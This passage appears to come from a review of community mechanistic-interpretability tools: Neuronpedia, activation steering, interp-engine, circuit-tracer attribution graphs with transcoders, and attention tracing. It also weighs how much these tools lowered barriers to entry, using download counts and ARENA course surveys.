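Neuronpedia has two kinds of search. The first compares the user's words with the labels of more than 50 million features and returns those with similar meanings, so mistakes in the labels affect its results. For example, Shone and Dunlap's neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the word "John" to the model's output, but its automated description doesn't mention John, so a search for "John" would probably miss it. The second kind runs the user's own text through the model and returns the features that fire most strongly, regardless of their labels.

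Other programs can do the same through the API, which received a record 100,000 calls in one day in June 2025. Some limits are tight. When Llama 3.3 70B was added in November 2025, one request could contain at most four prompts of 256 tokens. For large jobs, researchers can ask for higher limits at no charge or download the data. By autumn 2026, the site listed about 40 models and its data had grown to more than five terabytes.

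Steering takes a feature's direction, multiplies it by a chosen strength and adds the result to the activation while the model writes. With SAELens and the `HookedTransformer` from the earlier examples, it takes a few lines:

```python
sae = SAE.from_pretrained(
    release="gpt2-small-res-jb", sae_id="blocks.6.hook_resid_pre"
)
direction = sae.W_dec[1026].detach().to(model.cfg.device)

def steer(activation, hook):
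    return activation + 40 * direction

with model.hooks(fwd_hooks=[("blocks.6.hook_resid_pre", steer)]):
    print(model.generate("There are two options,", max_new_tokens=30))
```

On Neuronpedia, the user picks a feature and sets its strength with a slider, and the normal and steered replies appear side by side. A negative strength pushes the model away from the feature. Users can also upload their own direction, such as one from a probe. The sample request in Neuronpedia's *Steering* sets the strength to 38.5 and the multiplier to 4, so the server adds 154 times the direction to the activations at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B.

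The site offers three steering methods. The table shows what each does to an activation of (3, 4) when the direction is (1, 0) and the strength is 2:

| Method | Effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Additive (the default) | Adds the strength times the direction | (5, 4) |
| Orthogonal Decomp | Multiplies the part along the direction by the strength | (6, 4) |
| Projection Cap | Limits the part along the direction to the strength | (2, 4) |

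Adding a direction affects every token, whether or not the feature was active. Multiplying has no effect if the activation has no component along the direction. Capping changes only activations that go past the limit, so it suits attempts to keep a model within its normal range.

The strongest passages show what makes a feature fire, and steering shows what the feature causes, so users can check a label against both. If adding feature 1026 made GPT-2 small write long clarifications, that would support both of its labels. A single pair of replies is weak evidence, because at any temperature above zero the model picks its words partly at random, and two replies would differ even without steering. Users can fix the random seed, but they still need many prompts to separate the feature's effect from chance. The limit of 240 steering requests an hour is enough for that, but not for a study of thousands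 of features.

Steering with SAE features has a poor record as a way to control a model. Stanford researchers compared methods in a benchmark called AxBench and found that even simple baselines beat SAEs. Neuronpedia also hosts the AxBench data, and users can search for its "concepts" as an alternative to SAE features.

### Attention heads, then neurons again

Feature pages don't work for attention heads, because a head connects pairs of tokens and its behaviour on one makes sense only in relation to the other. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduced an interactive viewer for heads, developed at Anthropic. In June 2026 Neuronpedia adopted the viewer and published pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models.

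Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, demonstrate the viewer on Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has 192 heads (24 layers of 8). They look for an induction head, which continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. If "A B" appeared earlier and the model has just read "A" again, the head attends to the earlier "B". Their text repeats the name of a beetle, *Glenea anticepunctata*. When the user points at a token in the repeated name, lines lead back to the token that followed it in the earlier occurrence.

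To find this head among the 192, Lin and Chanin ranked them by an induction score, which is a head's average attention to such positions over many texts. The score measures one behaviour, so it avoids the vagueness of labels, but it can find only the kinds of head that someone has already defined. The lines also show only where a head attends, not what it copies from there.

Neuronpedia has also returned to neurons, the units it started with. According to its *Introduction*, visitors can now look at 8.6 million MLP neurons in ten models, with explanations from community researchers. This is more than 200 times the size of the original collection, which covered the 36,864 neurons in GPT-2 small. These pages have become more relevant since Tigges and colleagues argued for neurons over SAEs.

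Reading a neuron page takes more care than reading a feature page. An SAE feature's strength is never negative, whereas a neuron in most recent models can have strong activations of either sign. These models multiply two numbers to get a neuron's activation, a gate value $g$ and an input value $u$:

$$a = \text{Swish}(g) \times u, \qquad \text{Swish}(g) = \frac{g}{1 + e^{-g}}$$

When $g$ is large and positive, Swish leaves it almost unchanged, and the gate is open. When $g$ is negative, Swish returns a small negative number. If $u$ is −3, the activation is about −11.8 when $g$ is 4 and about +0.8 when $g$ is −1. If a neuron's $u$ is always negative, a list of its strongest positive activations would contain only weak values like +0.8 and omit every activation produced with the gate open.

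The neuron that adds "John" works this way, since its gate is open only on its negative activations. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) presents a tool for neurons of this type, built because the four combinations of signs sometimes have quite different functions. A researcher who looks only at positive examples may describe them correctly and still miss the neuron's main function.

### interp-engine

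Neuronpedia has to run the models for live tests and steering, and for years the software it used limited their size and speed. On 31 August 2026, Lin released interp-engine, which the team wrote to run all of the site's live work. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) describes it as built on the serving engine vLLM, with additions that read and change activations during generation.

interp-engine has 34 standard hook points, which are the same for every architecture from GPT-2 to Gemma 4. According to Lin, vLLM by itself supports only the residual stream. The 34 points also cover recent models with more than one residual stream, which do not fit the usual picture of a single running total. TransformerLens has long offered standard names too, but on slower code. A diagram on the project's site shows where each point sits in a model, and a calculator estimates which GPUs a given model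 and set of hook points need.

Lin reports that interp-engine's throughput on DeepSeek-V4-Flash was more than 40 times higher than that of Hugging Face's Transformers library. In a demonstration on the same model, both programs ran the Jacobian Lens, a method for seeing which concepts a model represents at each token, and interp-engine produced the same outputs about seven times faster. Throughput usually means the work completed across many requests at once, which vLLM is designed for, so the larger figure probably applies to a busy server and the smaller one to a single user. In the post, Lin does not mention the hardware or the number of simultaneous requests, but links to a file with results for several models.

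The smaller figure is close to an earlier result for *vLLM-Lens*, another tool built on vLLM. In the same OPT test that compared it with nnsight and TransformerLens, *vLLM-Lens* was 8.1 times faster than Transformers on one GPU and about 20 per cent slower than vLLM without any extraction. Much of the gain in both cases therefore seems to come from vLLM itself. Neuronpedia has used the extra speed to host larger models, accept longer texts and raise its request limits.

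The team checked accuracy by running more than 50 models through interp-engine, other interpretability engines and Transformers, and comparing the outputs. They found several errors in other engines, which Lin does not name, and helped to fix them. The scripts are public, and the team plans to rerun them periodically. Agreement between interp-engine and Transformers is fairly strong evidence of accuracy, because vLLM has its own implementations of many models and separate implementations are unlikely to contain the same mistake. Agreement with Transformers is weaker evidence for tools that wrap Hugging Face's code, since an error in that code would affect both outputs.

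## circuit-tracer: a laboratory's method released through community tools

Neuronpedia's pages describe features one at a time. To explain a model's answer, a researcher also has to find out which features active on the prompt led to it and how they affected one another. Researchers at Anthropic published a method for this in March 2025 and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose weights outsiders can't download. On 29 May, Anthropic released circuit-tracer, a Python library that applies the method to open-weight models. Two Anthropic Fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, wrote it with mentoring from Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey, who had helped to develop the method.

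### Transcoders

An SAE describes an activation but not the computation that produced it. Suppose one SAE finds a "Dallas" feature in the input to an MLP and another finds a "Texas" feature in its output. The MLP's neurons are nonlinear, so the effect of "Dallas" on "Texas" depends on everything else the MLP receives at that token. A transcoder gets round this by learning to imitate the MLP. It has the same two equations as an SAE and the same pressure to use few features, but it predicts a different vector:

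$$z = f(W_E\,x + b_E), \qquad \hat{y} = W_D\,z + b_D$$

Here $x$ is the MLP's input, $\hat{y}$ is the prediction of its output $y$, and $f$ is ReLU or a similar function. Each feature reads from the residual stream along one direction and writes back to it along another. The overlap between one feature's write direction and a second feature's read direction determines how strongly the first drives the second.

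With a separate transcoder for each MLP, the same feature often turns up in layer after layer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, traced a model's response to the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" and found a path of seven steps that consisted entirely of Copenhagen features. They therefore preferred cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

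$$\hat{y}^{\,\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_D^{\,\ell' \to \ell}\, z^{\,\ell'}$$

The seven steps were replaced by a few features in layer 1, and the average path from prompt to output shortened from 3.7 steps to 2.3. The shorter graph may be less accurate, though. In the per-layer version, Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other over several layers, and the cross-layer version leaves this out. If the model does work that way, the cross-layer graph shows a mechanism the model doesn't use.

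Cross-layer transcoders also take a lot of compute to train, because every feature needs a decoder for its own layer and each later one. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, so a cross-layer transcoder for it needs 351 decoder matrices instead of 26. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training one with 2 million features would take about 210 hours on an H100 GPU, and that training one with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,800 hours.

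Even a large transcoder reproduces a model's MLPs imperfectly. When the Anthropic team replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer research model with its largest cross-layer transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on half of the test texts. The test excluded easy cases, where the original model was more than 80 per cent sure of the right token. The graphs therefore need a correction for what the transcoders miss.

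### Computing an attribution graph

An attribution graph explains one prediction on one prompt. The computation has four steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record the strength of every active transcoder feature. At each layer and position, also record the error, which is the MLP's real output minus the transcoder's prediction.
2. Put the transcoders in place of the MLPs and add the errors back as constants. On this prompt, the resulting "local replacement model" gives exactly the same output as the original.
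3. Freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation divisors at the values they had in this run.
4. Calculate the direct effect of each node on every later one. The nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the likely next tokens.

Step 3 makes the arithmetic simple. Once its attention weights are constants, a head only copies a fixed linear transformation of a vector from one position to another, and dividing by a constant is linear too. The input to any feature, before its activation function, is therefore a weighted sum of everything that came earlier. For a source feature $s$ with strength $a_s$ and a target $t$, the edge and the target's total input are

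$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

In an invented example, a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives input from four nodes:

| Source | Strength × weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | 4 × 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "Capital" feature | 3 × 0.4 | 1.2 |
| "Large city" feature | 2 × −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Error node | – | 0.4 |

The total is 3.2. If the feature's threshold is 1, it fires, and the table accounts for its whole input.

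The weights come from a backward pass, the routine PyTorch uses in training to compute how a small change in each earlier number would affect a later one. Because the frozen model is linear, the result holds for large changes too. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses circuit-tracer to study whether models plan ahead, describes calling `.detach()` on the attention patterns and divisors, then `.backward()` once for each target. Each `.backward()` call gives the weights of all the edges into its target. Ameisen and colleagues credit the core of this calculation to earlier work on transcoders that Nanda co-wrote.

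The number of backward passes grows with the number of active features, and so with the length of the prompt. circuit-tracer starts from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if those cover 95 per cent of the probability. The user can limit how many features it processes.

A short prompt can still produce millions of edges, so the software prunes the graph before anyone looks at it. It makes all the contributions positive and divides them by their total, so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. In the example, "Texas" supplies 2.0 of 4.0, or half. If the "Austin" feature in turn supplies 0.6 of the input to the model's output, and "Texas" also supplies 0.1 directly, the influence of "Texas" is 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.4. With the shares in a matrix $A$, the same sum over paths of every length is

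$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

The software keeps the most influential nodes until they account for about 80 per cent of the total influence, then prunes the edges between them in a similar way. Ameisen and colleagues report that this usually cuts the number of nodes tenfold and the number of edges 500-fold. The choice of 80 per cent is subjective. On one prompt, their default left 55 nodes, while a threshold of 95 per cent left 236.

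### From Texas to California

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, tested the library on a question that Anthropic had already studied in Haiku. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model could first work out that the state is Texas, or it could have learned to associate Dallas directly with Austin. The code for the graph is short:

```python
from circuit_tracer import ReplacementModel, attribute

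model = ReplacementModel.from_pretrained(
    "google/gemma-2-2b", "mntss/clt-gemma-2-2b-2.5M"
)
graph = attribute(
    model, "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is"
)
```

The second name in `from_pretrained` refers to a cross-layer transcoder with 2.5 million features, which Hanna and colleagues trained. They read the examples that activated each important feature, labelled the features by hand and combined those with similar roles into groups called supernodes. One group, active at the word "Dallas", stood for Texas, and the graph for the same question about Oakland had a group that stood for California.

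The graph is a hypothesis about the original model, so the researchers tested it by changing the features. On the Dallas prompt, they multiplied the strengths of the Texas features by −4 and added the California features at 10 times their original strength, in layers 16 to 21. This lowered the probability Gemma gave "Austin" from 0.44 to 0.09 and made "Sacramento" the most likely word, at 0.30.

This is good evidence that Gemma uses a representation of the state. A change that only damaged the model would have lowered the probability of "Austin" without singling out the capital of California. However, the researchers pushed the features far beyond their normal strengths, so the experiment shows that the Texas features can affect the answer, but not how much the answer usually depends on them. The graph for Gemma also has shortcut paths directly from Dallas to Austin.

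The second case study uses the Spanish prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" ("Fact: Michael Jordan plays"), which Gemma normally continues with "baloncesto en la NBA". The graph had separate groups of features for basketball and for Spanish. When the Spanish features were set to −2 times their original strength, the model continued "basket for the Boston Celtics". The change of language fits the graph, though the paper shows only one continuation with the intervention and one without it.

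### What the library added, and what it is built on

According to Hanna and colleagues, only one earlier public library could find circuits made of features, and its users had to assemble a set of prompts and choose a measure of the behaviour. circuit-tracer needs only a single prompt. The largest model in earlier open work of this kind had 2 billion parameters. At its release, circuit-tracer supported Gemma 2 2B and a 1-billion-parameter Llama, and by the time of the paper in November 2025 it worked on models of up to 14 billion parameters. The transcoders are often much larger than the model, so the library keeps their decoders on disk and loads them as needed. Gemma 2 2B fits on the free GPU in Google Colab.

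The library relies on other tools for much of its work. Its main class, `ReplacementModel`, inherits by default from TransformerLens's `HookedTransformer`, so users can apply any TransformerLens hook to it. Its first Gemma transcoders came from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope. Anthropic published the code for its interactive graph viewer, and Decode Research built the viewer into Neuronpedia, where visitors can generate, label and share graphs without programming. Neuronpedia also supplies automated explanations, which the local version lacks. By August 2025, people had made more than 7,000 graphs on the site.

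Because circuit-tracer inherits from `HookedTransformer`, it could at first handle only models added to TransformerLens. `HookedTransformer` is also now due for removal. The paper therefore introduced a second backend built on nnsight. In January 2026, Chanin, Hanna and colleagues announced in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* that this backend could trace any model in Hugging Face's Transformers library if the user writes a short mapping of the model's parts. Neuronpedia used the backend to add graphs for Gemma 3.

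A model needs transcoders trained for it as well as a mapping. The library's package page, *circuit-tracer*, lists transcoder sets for models as large as Gemma 3 27B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B. It also describes the nnsight backend as experimental, and as slower and less memory-efficient than the default.

### Explaining attention

Because the attention patterns are frozen, a graph can show what a head copied from an earlier word but not why it attended to that word. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt". Haiku continues with "Sally", as an induction head would, but the graph only traces the answer to the earlier "Sally" and doesn't show why the model attended to it. They found many prompts on which this gap made the graphs "essentially useless".

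Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, proposed a remedy. Before the softmax, a head's attention score is the product of a query and a key. Both come from residual stream vectors, which are approximately sums of features, so the score is a sum over pairs:

$$\text{score} \approx \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, a_j \left( v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j \right)$$

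Here $i$ runs over the features at the attending position, $j$ over those at the other position, and $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. With 100 active features at each position there are 10,000 pairs, which the software sorts by size. In the Aunt Sally example, the largest pairs showed heads attending to names in general and to the names of aunts or uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from the heads' input at "Sally", Haiku predicted generic aunts' names instead.

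Kamath and colleagues also wanted to know which heads were responsible for each edge. The number of possible routes through heads between two transcoder features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them, so they switched to SAEs on the residual stream of every layer. Each edge then crosses only one attention layer, but it also passes through a real MLP, so the exact linear arithmetic that transcoders allowed no longer applies.

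OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai, kept the transcoders and added a sparse replacement for attention layers called Lorsa, short for low-rank sparse attention. In an early trial, *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) combined Lorsa with transcoders in a two-layer model and recovered the induction circuit, but the model was too weak to do much else worth studying. In April 2026, Lin, Chanin and Hanna added the team's graphs for Qwen3-1.7B to Neuronpedia (*Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*). Triangles represent attention features and circles represent transcoder features. Clicking a triangle shows the pairs of features that led it to attend from one position to another.

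Another approach is to change the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) retrained GPT-2 so that most attention weights were zero, then traced the edges between cross-layer transcoder features. The sparse model needed on average 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions to account for 90 per cent of an edge. The resulting graphs are simpler, but they describe the retrained model, not the GPT-2 that other people use.

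### Error nodes and single prompts

An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a researcher can't trace a path back past one. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a malware request written in scrambled capital letters, the model refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they couldn't tell from the graph what had caused the refusal. Unusual prompts like this are often the ones safety researchers most want to understand.

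Anthropic's team measures the problem with two scores. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes from the prompt's tokens rather than from error nodes. The completeness score is more lenient because it gives partial credit for nodes that errors explain only in part. On one prompt, a graph made with cross-layer transcoders scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness, while a graph made with per-layer transcoders scored 0.37 and 0.78.

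In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode Research published a joint review of this work, *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*. It reports that several groups had rebuilt the method independently and reproduced many of the original findings, although the small open models tended to have less interesting mechanisms than Haiku. It confirms that cross-layer transcoders generally do better, even with the same number of parameters. But it notes that in many cases error nodes are too common for anyone to trace the important circuits.

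Lindsey and colleagues retrained a set of GPT-2 transcoders so that the model with all of them in place would predict text more like the original. It did, but the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705. Later gains have been modest. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports that transcoders sharing a fixed budget of active features across all layers improved the replacement score by 0.04 and completeness by 0.008 over transcoders with a fixed budget for each layer.

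A graph with no error nodes could still be wrong about the mechanism, because a transcoder can match an MLP's outputs by a different route. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by making the same changes to the original model and its local replacement. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would be a perfect match), but the differences grew with each further layer. A graph therefore needs an intervention like the one on Texas before anyone relies on it.

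The joint review raises a related worry about arithmetic. Other researchers have found evidence that models represent numbers on a helix and add them using something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs of the same task instead show a collection of features for particular combinations of digits. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that sparse training "shatters" the geometry, because it rewards transcoders for preserving information but not shape. Each graph also covers only one prompt, so it can show how a model computed 57 + 39 but not how it adds numbers in general. Nobody has a reliable way to merge many graphs into one account. Hanna and colleagues name this as an open problem, along with labelling and grouping features, which people still do mostly by hand.

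A classifier can analyze many graphs without a person reading them. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds a graph for each step of a model's written reasoning and uses the graph's structure to predict whether the step is correct.

Researchers also disagree about whether transcoders improve on neurons. In Anthropic's tests, graphs made from ordinary MLP neurons, with weak activations set to zero, did clearly worse than graphs made from either kind of transcoder. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise", and builds replacement models from a model's strongest neurons with a few small learned corrections. If graphs made this way prove as readable as transcoder graphs, circuit-tracer's users could trace a new model without waiting for someone to train transcoders for it. Hanna and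 colleagues had already listed support for neurons among the features they hoped to add.

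## How far the tools lowered the cost of entry

Someone who starts interpretability research without a lab's support has to write code, find hardware, get trained components such as SAEs and transcoders, and work out which experiments are worth running. The five tools made some of these tasks much easier but helped little with others.

TransformerLens and nnsight mainly reduced the coding work involved. Nakauchi (2026) writes in *Survey of tools for mechanistic interpretability of transformer language models* that analysing a model's activations used to require advanced expertise, and that maturing tools are changing this.

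The libraries did less to reduce hardware needs. Sawant and Krejčí credit TransformerLens with reducing the need for large-scale computing, but that saving comes from the small models people study with it. GPT-2 small runs on a laptop whichever library loads it. NDIF and Neuronpedia helped more directly by running bigger models on their own servers. Better algorithms also helped. Automated Circuit Discovery, which finds a circuit by cutting one connection at a time and rerunning the model, takes about 8 minutes on one GPU for 50 sentences of the John and Mary kind. A later method, which traces contributions through a single run, takes about 5 seconds.

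The biggest saving came from reusing trained components, since a large cross-layer transcoder can take thousands of GPU hours to train. SAELens and circuit-tracer load published SAEs and transcoders with one call, so other groups can use them without training their own.

Whichever library they use, beginners still have to work out for themselves what to try. In *200 COP in MI*, his list of open problems for newcomers, Nanda asked which mindsets suit someone looking for a new circuit, what the common traps are, and which tool to use in an unfamiliar situation. He expected the answers to come from a mix of better techniques, better infrastructure and practical experience.

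### One experiment with and without a library

The patching sweep over every layer and position of GPT-2 small shows how much code a library saves. The version below uses only PyTorch's hooks. In it, `model` is Hugging Face's GPT-2, `clean` and `corrupted` are the tokenised sentences about John, Mary and the milk, and `john` and `mary` are the token IDs of the two names.

```python
import torch

saved = {}

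def save_input(layer):
    def hook(module, args):
        saved[layer] = args[0].clone()
    return hook

def patch_input(layer, position):
    def hook(module, args):
        x = args[0].clone()
        x[:, position] = saved[layer][:, position]
        return (x, *args[1:])
    return hook

layers = model.transformer.h
handles = [l.register_forward_pre_hook(save_input(i))
           for i, l in enumerate(layers)]
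with torch.no_grad():
    model(clean)
for handle in handles:
    handle.remove()

results = torch.zeros(len(layers), clean.shape[1])
for i, layer in enumerate(layers):
    for position in range(clean.shape[1]):
        handle = layer.register_forward_pre_hook(patch_input(i, position))
        with torch.no_grad():
            logits = model(corrupted).logits[0, -1]
        handle.remove()
        results[i, position] = logits[john] - logits[mary]
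```

With TransformerLens, and `model` loaded through that library, the same experiment is:

```python
from transformer_lens import patching

def metric(logits):
    return logits[0, -1, john] - logits[0, -1, mary]

_, cache = model.run_with_cache(clean)
results = patching.get_act_patch_resid_pre(model, corrupted, cache, metric)
```

The library replaces more than 25 lines with five. This is convenient, but 25 lines wouldn't keep a competent programmer out of the field. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues show a smaller saving, from six lines of PyTorch hooks to three of nnsight for setting three neurons. The PyPI page for *InterpLens*, a viewer built on TransformerLens, gives the usual requirement as "hundreds of lines" for every new model, but its developers are promoting an alternative and include the plotting code in that figure.

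TransformerLens saves more work when an experiment goes inside a layer. To patch one head's queries in Hugging Face's GPT-2, a researcher has to separate them from the keys and values and reshape them by head. Llama already keeps queries, keys and values separate, so the GPT-2 code has to be rewritten for it. A TransformerLens user picks a different ready-made function, which works for both models.

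Shorter code also means less waiting. In the library's documentation, Nanda says he wanted to make the gap between having an idea and seeing the result as small as possible, so that research would "feel like play". The benefit of a shorter wait is hard to measure, but it may matter more than the number of lines saved to someone trying twenty ideas in an afternoon.

To find a feature for a concept on Neuronpedia, a visitor types a phrase such as "neurons in the brain" into the search box and opens a matching feature's page. Without the site, they would have to collect passages and pay for labels for all of an SAE's features before searching them.

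But someone who already knows the concept can often skip the SAE. Contrastive activation addition, which Sawant and Krejčí describe, needs only $N$ pairs of texts, one with the concept and one without. The direction is the average difference between their activations $a$ at one layer:

$$v = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( a(x_i^+) - a(x_i^-) \right)$$

This takes a few lines of code in any of the libraries, so Neuronpedia's advantage is greatest for people who don't program or don't yet know what they are looking for.

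### What the usage figures count

DepScope, a site that tracks packages on the Python index PyPI, lists 18,241 weekly downloads for SAELens at the start of May 2026 on its *sae-lens* page. It lists 19,350 for TransformerLens that spring and 6,807 for nnsight in March.

The first two numbers overlap because installing SAELens normally also installs TransformerLens, which it depends on. If every SAELens download had included a new download of TransformerLens, only about 1,100 of the 19,350 TransformerLens downloads would have come from anywhere else. The true number is probably well above that, but the ratio between the three tools is weak evidence of which one researchers prefer.

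According to *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* in the Python Packaging User Guide, PyPI doesn't display download counts because the installer's cache lowers them, private mirrors can raise or lower them, scripts inflate them, and a high count doesn't make a package good. A student who reinstalls TransformerLens in a new Colab session every day adds seven downloads a week, while a company that keeps its own copy may add one a year.

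The number of projects is a slightly better measure. In 2025, a commenter on Manifund, a site where people fund small projects, counted over 500 public code repositories that relied on TransformerLens, some of them from well-known safety organisations. The count includes abandoned projects and homework but excludes private code. The early examples in TransformerLens's own gallery better show what outsiders could do. They include Connor Kissane's partial replication of Anthropic's paper on induction heads and a set of scripts for studying decision transformers, a different kind of model.

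User surveys could show what people struggled with before and after they had the tools, but there is little survey evidence. Two documents sought relevant responses but contain none. *What open source tooling does AI safety research need*, a forum post, asked safety researchers which tools they wished they had and gave TransformerLens as an example of the kind of answer it wanted. Northeastern University's *Participant Information Sheet for Exempt Research* (2025) invited people to take part in a study of their experiences and "pain points" with interpretability.

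### ARENA

The best-documented group of newcomers are the students of ARENA, a five-week course in London for people moving into technical AI safety. One week covers transformers and interpretability and includes TransformerLens. Callum McDougall, who founded the course, wrote on Manifund that the library had been "invaluable" in creating it. According to the report on the 2023 course, the curriculum also drew on Jacob Hilton's deep learning course and a bootcamp run by the nonprofit Redwood Research.

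The organisers survey every student before and after. These are the results of the two courses in 2026, with confidence on a scale of 10:

| | ARENA 7.0, January–February | ARENA 8.0, May–June |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | about 370 | 571 |
| Students at the end | 29 | 26 |
| Confidence in interpretability | 3.7 → 7.0 | 3.7 → 6.4 |
| Confidence in identifying circuits | 4.2 → 8.7 | 4.3 → 7.9 |
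| Estimated time to learn the week's material alone | 3.2 weeks | 2.4 weeks |

The students learned a good deal, or at least felt they had, but it's much harder to credit TransformerLens for it. In the later course, confidence in reinforcement learning rose from 3.0 to 6.0 and in evaluating language models from 3.7 to 7.3. Both gains were larger than the one in interpretability, and both came in weeks unrelated to the library. Good teaching and a full-time schedule would explain all three gains. One student said the course's main benefit was that it "provided the structure and motivation for it to actually happen".

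The students also weren't typical beginners. Applicants had to pass a coding test and an interview, 12 of the 26 held or were working towards a doctorate, and eight had already worked or done research in AI safety. The organisers say that ARENA is not a true entry-level programme.

Job outcomes are even weaker evidence about the tools. Six of the 26 had full-time safety jobs lined up at the end, but all six had their offers before the course began. Another six were applying for jobs, two of them as a direct result of attending. In the winter course, four were in hiring processes and one credited ARENA for it. The reports count AI safety jobs in general and don't separate out interpretability.

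The table shows a falling estimate of self-study time for interpretability, which was 3.5 weeks in the autumn 2025 course. The estimate may have fallen because several students in the summer course found the interpretability week too intense, and some got only about halfway through the material. AI tutors and coding assistants could also have made it quicker to learn alone, but then the estimates for the other weeks should have fallen too. Between the two 2026 courses, the estimate for reinforcement learning rose from 3.0 to 3.3 weeks and the one for the basics of neural networks from 1.6 to 2.6.

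### Other things that got cheaper

The libraries need open-weight models, but those models can't fully explain why the field became easier to enter. OpenAI released GPT-2's weights in 2019, and Colab was already offering free GPUs, so Nanda had both when he left Anthropic. He still found the work frustrating enough to write a library. This is one person's account, and he was used to working with Garcon at Anthropic, but it suggests that researchers with open models and free hardware still needed better tools.

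The effect of mentoring is harder to separate from that of the tools because mentoring helped produce them. Bloom wrote the first version of SAELens on a mentoring programme, and programmes like ARENA then taught the next group to use the libraries he and Nanda had built. A newcomer in 2024 typically got the library, a teacher and fellow students together.

Tutorials also make it hard to tell how much TransformerLens itself made the field easier to enter. By early 2023, when Nanda spoke to AXRP, he had published a step-by-step guide to getting started, a long explainer of the field's ideas, video walkthroughs of papers and the list of 200 open problems, all within about a year of releasing the library. If more people entered the field after 2022, counts of downloads or papers could not separate the effect of his library from that of his teaching materials.

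I can only guess how much the tools mattered overall compared with tutorials and mentoring, but they made the difference for work that needs a trained SAE or per-head activations that the model's code never stores. Tutorials and mentoring can't replace either. For a first experiment on GPT-2's residual stream, a good tutorial with 25 lines of PyTorch would probably have worked nearly as well.

### Did convenience narrow the field?

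A tool that makes some experiments easy may draw people away from better ones. Nearly every TransformerLens tutorial starts with GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, and critics worry that much of the field never moved on. The survey by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that most papers since early 2023 used only weak models. Sawant and Krejčí's 2026 review similarly concludes that most detailed circuit analyses concern small models, narrow tasks or synthetic benchmarks, and that there is a wide gap between explaining a behaviour in GPT-2 small and explaining planning or deception in a leading model.

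Neither source shows that the libraries caused this. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues recorded which model each paper studied, but not which software it used. Sawant and Krejčí recorded whether each source's code was open and how large its models were, which is close to the data needed, but they published no totals. People with one GPU would have studied small models even without the libraries.

On AXRP, Nanda accepted part of the criticism. He said the field's best results were on neat, algorithmic tasks, and that the evidence was consistent with the methods failing completely beyond some level of difficulty. But he said small models had been a better guide than he expected. He and his colleagues at Anthropic first found induction heads in two-layer toy models, then in every transformer they checked, up to 13 billion parameters.

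The evidence from the John and Mary task is more mixed. In GPT-2 small, researchers traced the task to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Sawant and Krejčí describe a Mamba model with 370 million parameters that solves it differently, by shifting each name one position forward and doing the key computation in its 39th layer. Someone who had studied only GPT-2 would have been wrong about how Mamba solves the task. But the comparison was possible only because many people had worked on the same small task, and researchers can test newer circuit-finding methods on it because the answer is known.

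The objection is stronger for SAEs. SAELens and Neuronpedia let people work with SAEs without training any, at a time when, as Google DeepMind's team later judged, the field was putting too much effort into the method. But the excessive enthusiasm started in the laboratories, including DeepMind, and did not depend on community tools. Published SAEs also made the method easier to criticise. Chanin could show how noisy a benchmark was by rerunning it on an existing SAE, without first training one.

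If researchers do choose models for convenience, their choices should change now that TransformerLens can load thousands of them. Some work from late 2026 uses newer and much larger models, such as the 35-billion-parameter Qwen model that Tigges and colleagues studied. But they work at a company, so their choice is weak evidence of what students will do.

### When an agent can write the hooks

In April 2026, Lin and colleagues wrote that building an interpretability tool or starting a research project with a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs by itself, was often "a matter of a few dollars and a well-crafted prompt".

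One example is MechInterp-Replication, a framework for repeating published experiments on other models. Zach Goldfine made it while learning the field from ARENA's online material. The user asks an agent such as Claude Code to replicate a named paper on a named model and submit the results, and small models run on a MacBook. Goldfine's first attempt was a draft replication of Anthropic's paper on representations of emotions in Claude. It covered six open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, whereas a few years earlier a student would have had trouble repeating a lab's experiment on one model.

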